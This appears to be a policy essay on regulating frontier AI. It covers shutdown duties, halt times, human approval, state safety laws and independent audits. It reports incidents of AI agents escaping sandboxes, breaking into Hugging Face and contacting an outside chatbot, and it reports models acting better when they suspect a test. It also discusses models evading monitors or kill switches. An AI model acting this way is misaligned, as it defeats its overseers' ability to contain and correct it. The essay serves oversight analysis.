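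### Why SB 1047's shutdown duty disappeared

California nearly adopted a much more specific requirement. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before they began training the largest models, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model, and every modified version of it that the developer controlled.

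An early version of the bill alarmed people who release open-weight models, since no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but opposition to the bill continued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed the shutdown duty itself.

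CSIS found the shutdown duty in none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It describes the duty as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, without significant support from the groups that lawmakers consulted, which included AI companies. The laws that did pass were more modest and resembled what companies were already doing. So the duty seems to have disappeared because it lacked support, not because anyone had shown that a developer can't shut down a model it runs itself. Companies had made related promises of their own. METR's 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share.

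The Hugging Face break-in revived the idea in Washington. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down their AI systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that this would include stopping the model from running, cutting off users and shutting the model down completely. An inspector could test each of these and time how long it takes. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, and penalties would reach $2 million a day, or more for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

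The bill also requires companies to report certain events, including a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, a model hiding an ability from its monitors, and a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) gives the definition of this scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Sabotage of a shutdown is fairly easy to recognise, at least if somebody has tried to shut the model down. The developer's intention is more open to argument, because OpenAI intended its agents to attack computer systems, but not the ones they attacked.

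The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the activity. The bill also applies only if the model cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model might earn nothing, and so fall outside the bill, in the months when its developer knows least about it.

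It is also somewhat unclear what a kill switch should shut down, as *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) notes. Stopping one agent harms almost nobody, but shutting down the model that the clinical assistant runs on would take the assistant away from every hospital at once. A sensible rule would therefore require a developer to be able to stop a single job, a single customer's access or the whole model.

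### What OpenAI can halt, and how fast

By November 2026 OpenAI had built something close to what SB 1047 would have required, at least for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research computers, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers this system along with the company's other safeguards. A Japanese-language article from the news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes that document in detail.

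The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on a researcher having written a stop function into a particular program. The delay occurs because the computers store permission to run the model for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. The output of frontier models also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. This is sensible in research, where a needless halt wastes some time and money, but it could be dangerous on a hospital ward, which is presumably why Article 14 requires a halt in a "safe state".

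Thirty-five seconds is a short time for one agent, but OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, and that many agents do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. A regulator that set a maximum halt time might therefore want a shorter limit for larger groups.

The more serious limit is that the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task that involved searching used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. A 35-second halt would be about a third of one percent of that total of up to 168 minutes. Control Room should save most of the time if staff spent it finding the job and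 working out how to stop it, but a faster switch would hardly have helped if they spent most of it deciding what to do. An inspector would need to time the whole sequence, from the model's first forbidden action to its last output.

OpenAI has since made its response less dependent on people. When monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls in the security team. OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary, and has its strongest models continually try to break out. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added two independent layers of blocking.

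Other companies have made claims that are harder to compare. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The safeguards may have held, but checking such a long argument takes experts and a good deal of cooperation, whereas a regulator can check a halt time in an afternoon. Judging by the article's headline, monitoring also takes considerable compute, which gives a company a reason to do less of it unless its rivals have to do the same.

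### Do human overseers catch errors?

Article 14 and any rule that a human must approve an agent's riskier actions rely on a person noticing that something is wrong and stepping in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that people who are supposed to make the final decision may stop exercising their own judgement and approve whatever the system suggests.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that they were told came from an AI system, some of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study used scans rather than long tasks by agents, but an overseer would probably not find an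 agent's work easier to judge, since there is far more of it.

The volume of actions alone makes human approval difficult. A person who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. During training, OpenAI's models carry out huge numbers of operations that nobody reviews individually, which is among the reasons the company gives for relying on containment at that stage. For staff who use its coding tool Codex, OpenAI by default requires an automatic reviewer that sends actions that look dangerous back to the user. People then have fewer and more important decisions to make, but an action the reviewer wrongly passes may never reach a person.

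OpenAI also found that checking one action at a time is not enough for models that work for hours or weeks, because each step can look harmless even when the task as a whole is not. An approver would need a summary of the task so far, which another model would probably write.

Human approval can still be useful, but a rule that only requires a human to be present will not achieve much. A regulator could require evidence that the human stops bad requests. The company, or better the inspector, would plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many the approver stopped. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans. If an approver stopped all of 100 planted requests, the rule of 3/n would put the miss rate below about 3%, again assuming that the planted requests resemble the real ones. A hospital could run the same test with wrong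 doses, as long as none could reach a patient.

### Can the law require more than process?

Many people in the field would object that most of these tests leave out the central question of alignment, which is whether a model reliably tries to do what its developers intend. Nobody can yet measure alignment with any confidence. On this view, the law can only require companies to follow a careful process, because any numerical requirement would be falsely precise.

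The evidence supports the first part of the objection. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* that, in the current state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Training does improve behaviour, and the improvement can carry over to new situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 kinds of test unlike its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that it behaved better in those cases. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

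A regulator could not fairly enforce a legal limit on "misalignment" with evidence of the quality available in the 2026 cases. Claude Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would do harm. This suggests that its training had affected what it said more than what it did. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but according to The Next Web, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has acknowledged that the reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives.

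The law can require measurable results as well as process. Halting and containment depend on the computers around the model as much as on the model itself, and inspectors can measure them without knowing what the model is trying to do. They can count the jobs connected to the halt system, time a halt, and attempt an escape to see how long the alarm takes. OpenAI already publishes several of these figures, so a regulator should be able to ask for them.

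This reply is stronger for models in research than for models in use. OpenAI can keep a research model offline. Once its staff use the model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. The clinical assistant needs access to patient records to work. For a system like that, a regulator can require narrow permissions, logs and a working stop button, but much of the remaining risk depends on how the model behaves.

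Containment also has to hold against models that don't exist yet. A test shows what today's strongest model can't get through, but the next one may be more persistent, as the model that spent an hour on its sandbox was. DW mentions that a model might one day learn to bypass a kill switch, and adds that any law on kill switches would depend on the cooperation of private companies. Ansari rates none of the twenty methods of supervising models in use as adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model and wants to evade the rules. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it, though controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. An inspector may have nothing left to test when an open-weight model runs on private computers.

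Process requirements still help connect these measurements to a decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

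A safety case for a training run might claim that the agents can't reach the internet, and that if one did, staff would stop it before it caused serious harm. The evidence for the first claim would be attempts to break out, and for the second, detection and halt times. OpenAI's September incident, eight days before it published these guidelines, disproved the first claim for the system as it then was. For the second, it gave a time of up to 168 minutes. A regulator could reasonably ask what an agent might do in that time, and refuse to accept the case until the company could answer or had shortened the time. The regulator could do this without settling whether the model was aligned.

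Safety cases are easier to fake when they contain no such figures. OpenAI now requires a review of a model and its safeguards before staff can use the model, and another before public release. It may pause training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, but it sets the standard for that evidence itself. It has also proposed that all leading developers pass shared checks before exceeding agreed limits on capability, starting with checks on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the pass mark (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

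## Who should write the safety standard, the company or the state?

OpenAI can set its own standard of evidence because US law does not set one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. All three let the developer write its own safety framework and then legally require the developer to follow it. Supporters think this is the most workable way to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. Critics object that a company can comply with a poor framework, and can weaken a good one when it becomes inconvenient. They want the government to write minimum standards that every framework must meet.

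### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

The steps are easiest to follow in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

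Such a company must write a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must publish the framework on its website, review it at least once a year, and follow it. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

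California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk. The developer has a defence against the last charge if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

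SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of outside evaluators, but does not require it to use them. Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus until two outside teams have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. If the developer releases the model after hearing from only one team, it has broken the law. But if the framework had promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the developer could probably have released the same model without any outside testing.

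### The three state laws compared

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

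Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same template. They share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The differences below come from the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

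| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Content of the framework | Describes the company's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the company handles the same ten | Describes the company's approach to the same ten |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
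| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Agency's power to make rules | Mainly to recognise equivalent federal rules | Broad | Mainly to recognise equivalent federal rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
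| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Of these laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so New York's 72-hour reporting deadline did not yet apply to the company.

New York's law gives the state the most room to influence what goes into a framework. The words "in detail" give officials a reason to reject a vague document, and the new office can write rules to implement the law. It may also consider further publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Large developers will pay for the office in proportional shares, so its budget should depend less on the state's finances. It is less clear that the office could set a maximum level of risk, because the law doesn't contain one.

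The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. A prosecutor might count one failure as several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them.

### What nine sets of rules have in common

CSIS compared these three laws with SB 1047, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. In all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models, and takes steps to reduce them.

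These measures differ in whom and what they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers, while SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. The European rules include risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, but the American laws cover only mass-casualty or billion-dollar disasters.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies the American laws cover. In May 2026, public estimates placed only three models above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Other developers may have crossed that threshold without outsiders knowing. SB 53 makes some provision for this problem. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

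According to CSIS, the agreement on four measures arose because much the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in the drafting everywhere, and because the American bills tended to lose whatever industry opposed most. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both required outside evaluation at some point but lost the requirement before they became law. An early version of the RAISE Act would also have forbidden developers to release high-risk models. After SB 53 passed in its milder form, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. The four measures are therefore good evidence of what large developers will accept, most of whom were already doing something similar. They are much weaker evidence of what would prevent a disaster, and CSIS itself calls them a minimum common denominator.

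### The case for company-written frameworks

*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to avoid both regulating too early and waiting too long. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators can use these disclosures to write better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

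The events of 2026 give this argument some support. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots' answers to users and barely covered research agents leaving notes for one another on a software server. SB 53's list of topics is general enough to include a model that gets around its developer's oversight during internal use. OpenAI therefore had to describe how it managed that risk, even though California's legislators could not have predicted what form it would take.

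Publication also lets people compare companies' promises. If one company promises outside testing before every release and another promises none, researchers, journalists and the second company's own staff can ask why. Legislators can see which promises prove practical before requiring them of every company.

California's "trust but verify" approach depends heavily on trust at present, and the "verify" half is less developed. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect developers or see the data behind their risk summaries. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state will need stronger ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own development.

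### A weak framework can satisfy the law

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, complains that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard. He says a developer must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it, and follow it.

Companies' existing safety plans do not look strong enough to settle who should write the standard. CSIS cites three sets of outside ratings. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' risk management, gave its best-rated company 34%. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B− for keeping the Seoul commitments, and the other leading developers a C or worse. All three organisations want stricter safety measures, and they work mostly from public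 documents, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. But a state that checked only whether these companies followed their own frameworks could not act on low scores, even if it agreed with them.

A company can also change its framework without official approval. All three laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change, but they do not set a standard for the justification. They also do not make clear which version binds the company during those 30 days.

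Companies have already loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it would publicly announce any such change. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, and it supports a rule that binds every developer. Under the state laws, a company could make either change by publishing it with an explanation.

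The laws may even discourage precise commitments, because a developer is fined for breaking its framework and a vague commitment is harder to break. A developer that promises only to "consider" testing almost certainly can't lose in court over it, while one that promises testing by two outside teams can. Companies' lawyers will notice this incentive to be vague, and New York's requirement of detail only partly counteracts it.

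### Minimum standards that can rise but not fall

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would keep the company-written framework but have a federal regulator set minimum standards for its content. The rules would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would therefore cover a well-funded new company with no sales, whereas the main duties in the state laws would not apply to it until its revenue passed $500 million.

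Each framework would have to address five areas: biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough. It would also state which results oblige it to act and when it will tell the government. A named company officer would be responsible for carrying this out.

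The regulator would then revise the minimum on a fixed cycle, using companies' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings. It could set the minimum above industry practice. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of the others in the next cycle. It could replace a technical requirement as methods improved, but it could not lower the margin of safety. Companies could still revise their frameworks, but not below the minimum.

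ARI separates the compliance check from the adequacy check. In the example of the two outside teams, an examiner doing a compliance check would ask whether both teams had tested the model before release. An adequacy check would ask whether two teams are enough, how long they had, and whether they knew anything about making viruses. ARI would eventually let accredited private bodies help with compliance checks, but it would never let the government delegate adequacy checks, because how much safety is enough is a public policy decision.

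The state laws provide almost entirely for compliance checks. Even the yearly audit in Illinois examines whether the developer has complied with the law, which does not require a minimum level of safety.

### Does the government know enough to write them?

The state can probably write some of the requirements itself. A regulator can ask every developer how quickly its halt system works without knowing how to build one. Suppose four developers reported halt times of 35 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and an hour. The regulator could require five minutes within a year, because three of the four had shown that it was possible, and then tighten the limit. It could set similar minimum standards for how quickly developers notice an escape, or how many outside teams test a model. The regulator would be using the companies' own knowledge, and no company would be allowed to do much worse than its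 competitors.

In a few areas, officials know more than the companies. Governments have classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that a developer may never see, and a standard for testing AI for risks related to these weapons would be worse without it.

Loss of control is much harder because tests reveal so little about it that any numerical limit would be close to a guess. *From Principles to Rules* recommends judging companies' practices instead of writing detailed rules. That advice is more persuasive here, and ARI partly follows it by asking developers to justify their tests. An official can reject a bad justification without knowing the correct test.

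The rule that standards can never fall may discourage a developer from revealing a costly new safeguard, because demonstrating it could make it compulsory. A leading company might instead promote an expensive measure that its smaller rivals can't afford. The regulator could also get stuck with a test that no longer works. ARI would let it substitute another test as long as the margin of safety didn't shrink, but nobody can yet measure that margin reliably for rare disasters. The rule is therefore much easier to apply to halt times than to the risk of losing control of a model.

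Staffing is another problem, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a framework, and companies and governments compete to hire them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A federal regulator would hire from the same small group. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring authority. Without them, its minimum standards would probably just summarize what companies already do.

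Even a well-staffed regulator could fall behind if AI begins to do most AI research. Because of this risk, ARI proposes confidential quarterly reports on how far each developer has automated its research, including what share of its computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a person examines. A developer would have four business days to report a major change. These reports would at least show the regulator when its standards were about to go out of date.

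Without written standards, the state may still intervene. According to ARI, the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified. A company then has to meet a government standard it can't read, and the public can't judge whether the standard is good.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The two disagreed about whether OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for the model, which the company had rated as high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had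 complied, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The case illustrates a further advantage that this system gives the company, which not only writes the rule but is also the first to decide what it means when the wording is unclear.

The state acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already been building up his office's expertise in AI (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

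The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine covering conduct that harms or endangers a community, and the state can use it without SB 53. The accusation of misleading the public overlaps with SB 53's ban on false statements, but ordinary consumer law also forbids deception.

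This matters because SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho adds that the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake. If the nuisance claim reaches judgment, a court will have to assess OpenAI's conduct by a standard that neither the company nor a regulator wrote. That decision would come months or years after the event, and other developers would have to guess how it applied to them.

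### Could federal law displace the state laws?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state laws.

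On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Development and deployment could be hard to separate, since a safety framework covers both how a company trains a model and how it decides to release it. Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" under the draft, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards.

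The draft would keep much of what the states have done. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks, with the same revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Fines would be much heavier, at up to $1 million a day. But states could not require more for three years. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bonta had warned in February against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its failure to pass laws on data protection and AI.

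But developers fairly complain that three laws with three agencies and different deadlines mean extra paperwork for much the same safety measures. ARI would solve this with equivalence. A developer that met a federal requirement would automatically satisfy a state one, but only if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Illinois already has a version of this in SB 315, which lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead of the state's if they are at least as strict on reporting incidents and require an independent audit.

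## Who should check that companies keep to the standard?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they do. The Attorney General can sue over a broken commitment only after somebody has noticed it, and the first public accusation under the law came from a watchdog group. Routine checks would probably find more broken commitments. Companies could have their own staff do these checks or hire an auditor, and governments could license private verifiers or send in their own examiners.

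### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Best, including things nobody wrote down | Weak, since managers can overrule them | Potentially everything | As large as the company will pay for |
| Auditor the company hires | Partial, but can compare several companies | Limited, since the client can change auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Small, but could grow with demand |
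| Licensed independent verification organisation | Much like a hired auditor's | Depends on the rules about fees and conflicts of interest | Whatever the law requires | No established market yet |
| Government examiners | Uneven, but includes classified information on weapons | No stake in sales, but open to political pressure | Whatever the law can compel | Depends on budgets and government pay |

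A company's own staff know the most, but their knowledge may not reach anyone who can act on it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' activity in late May 2026, yet the managers who restarted the cybersecurity tests in July didn't know about the message board. Internal checkers also work for the people whose plans they may have to delay. It would help if they reported to a committee of the board of directors, though the directors have an interest in sales too.

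An outside auditor has less to lose from bad news, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. That choice can help a weak framework pass even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 30% chance of approving a company's weak framework. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, the framework would pass 30% of the time. If the company could find out which auditors were inclined to approve and hire one of them, it would pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5).

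*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says that outside assessment reduces conflicts of interest and brings in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they intend to. Outside assessors face the same problem as developers when a model recognises a test. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that a bad system of outside checks could protect companies more than people. For example, a company might use a favourable report on a shallow audit to reassure customers and legislators.

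### What a frontier AI audit would examine

The most detailed plan for outside checks is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to confidential information. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would therefore include a compliance check and at least part of an adequacy check.

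Some of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain business from it, including METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to read its case for audits with some care, although these authors also know best what current audits miss.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- People may misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks.
- The model may cause harm that nobody intended, because it is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal.
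- Thieves may steal the model or its users' data.
- Wide use may have social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The last of these goes well beyond the American state laws. The clinical assistant's dosing errors would fall under the second.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one model can give a false picture of the risk. The audit would cover the company's software, computing hardware and decision-making, as well as models it uses only internally. An audit limited to OpenAI's products in June 2026 would have left out Internal Model 1, the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

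### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one particular system | Relies heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
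| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | Sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes few of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

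Under the plan, an auditor's access depends on the level and scope of the audit. It might include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and interviews with staff. At present, developers usually grant such access through private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment takes place and what the assessor publishes. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

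The Hugging Face incident suggests what audits at different levels might achieve. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released in July, could have tested it thoroughly without finding the message board. An AAL-2 auditor who interviewed several teams would have had a fair chance of hearing about the board, if someone thought it worth mentioning. Nobody appears to have hidden it deliberately, so the auditor wouldn't have needed to be able to detect deception, the requirement that makes AAL-4 so difficult.

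Developers will worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and give the auditor a summary. But the auditor would have to trust that system, which is awkward if the audited company built it.

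Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or the software around it. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. They would occasionally review slow-changing matters in depth, such as how the company is run, and use automatic monitoring for fast-changing ones. A new release would trigger an extra review, as would a serious incident if someone recognised it.

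Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards for the profession, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

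Companies don't have to take part in the plan unless a government adopts it, but public buyers could put some pressure on them. If a public hospital refused to buy the clinical assistant without a recent audit of the underlying model, the software firm would have to ask the developer for one. The full report would go to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator, and the hospital might see only a summary. The summary would at least have to state the level of assurance, so the hospital could tell whether the audit was a brief test of one system or a review of the whole company.

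### The audits that Illinois and the EU require

Three states have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois's, SB 315, requires an outside audit. IAPP's *A view from DC*, written for an association of privacy professionals, calls this the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws. Every year, a large developer must have an independent auditor examine whether it has complied. Developers don't need to have a framework for the auditor to examine until 1 January 2028, so the requirement will produce little evidence before then.

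The Illinois audit requirement could still influence federal law. SB 315 accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they include an independent audit, so a federal law without one would have to override the Illinois requirement to replace it.

The EU's code of practice instead requires developers that have signed it to have qualified independent evaluators test each of their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the code's conditions for comparison, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

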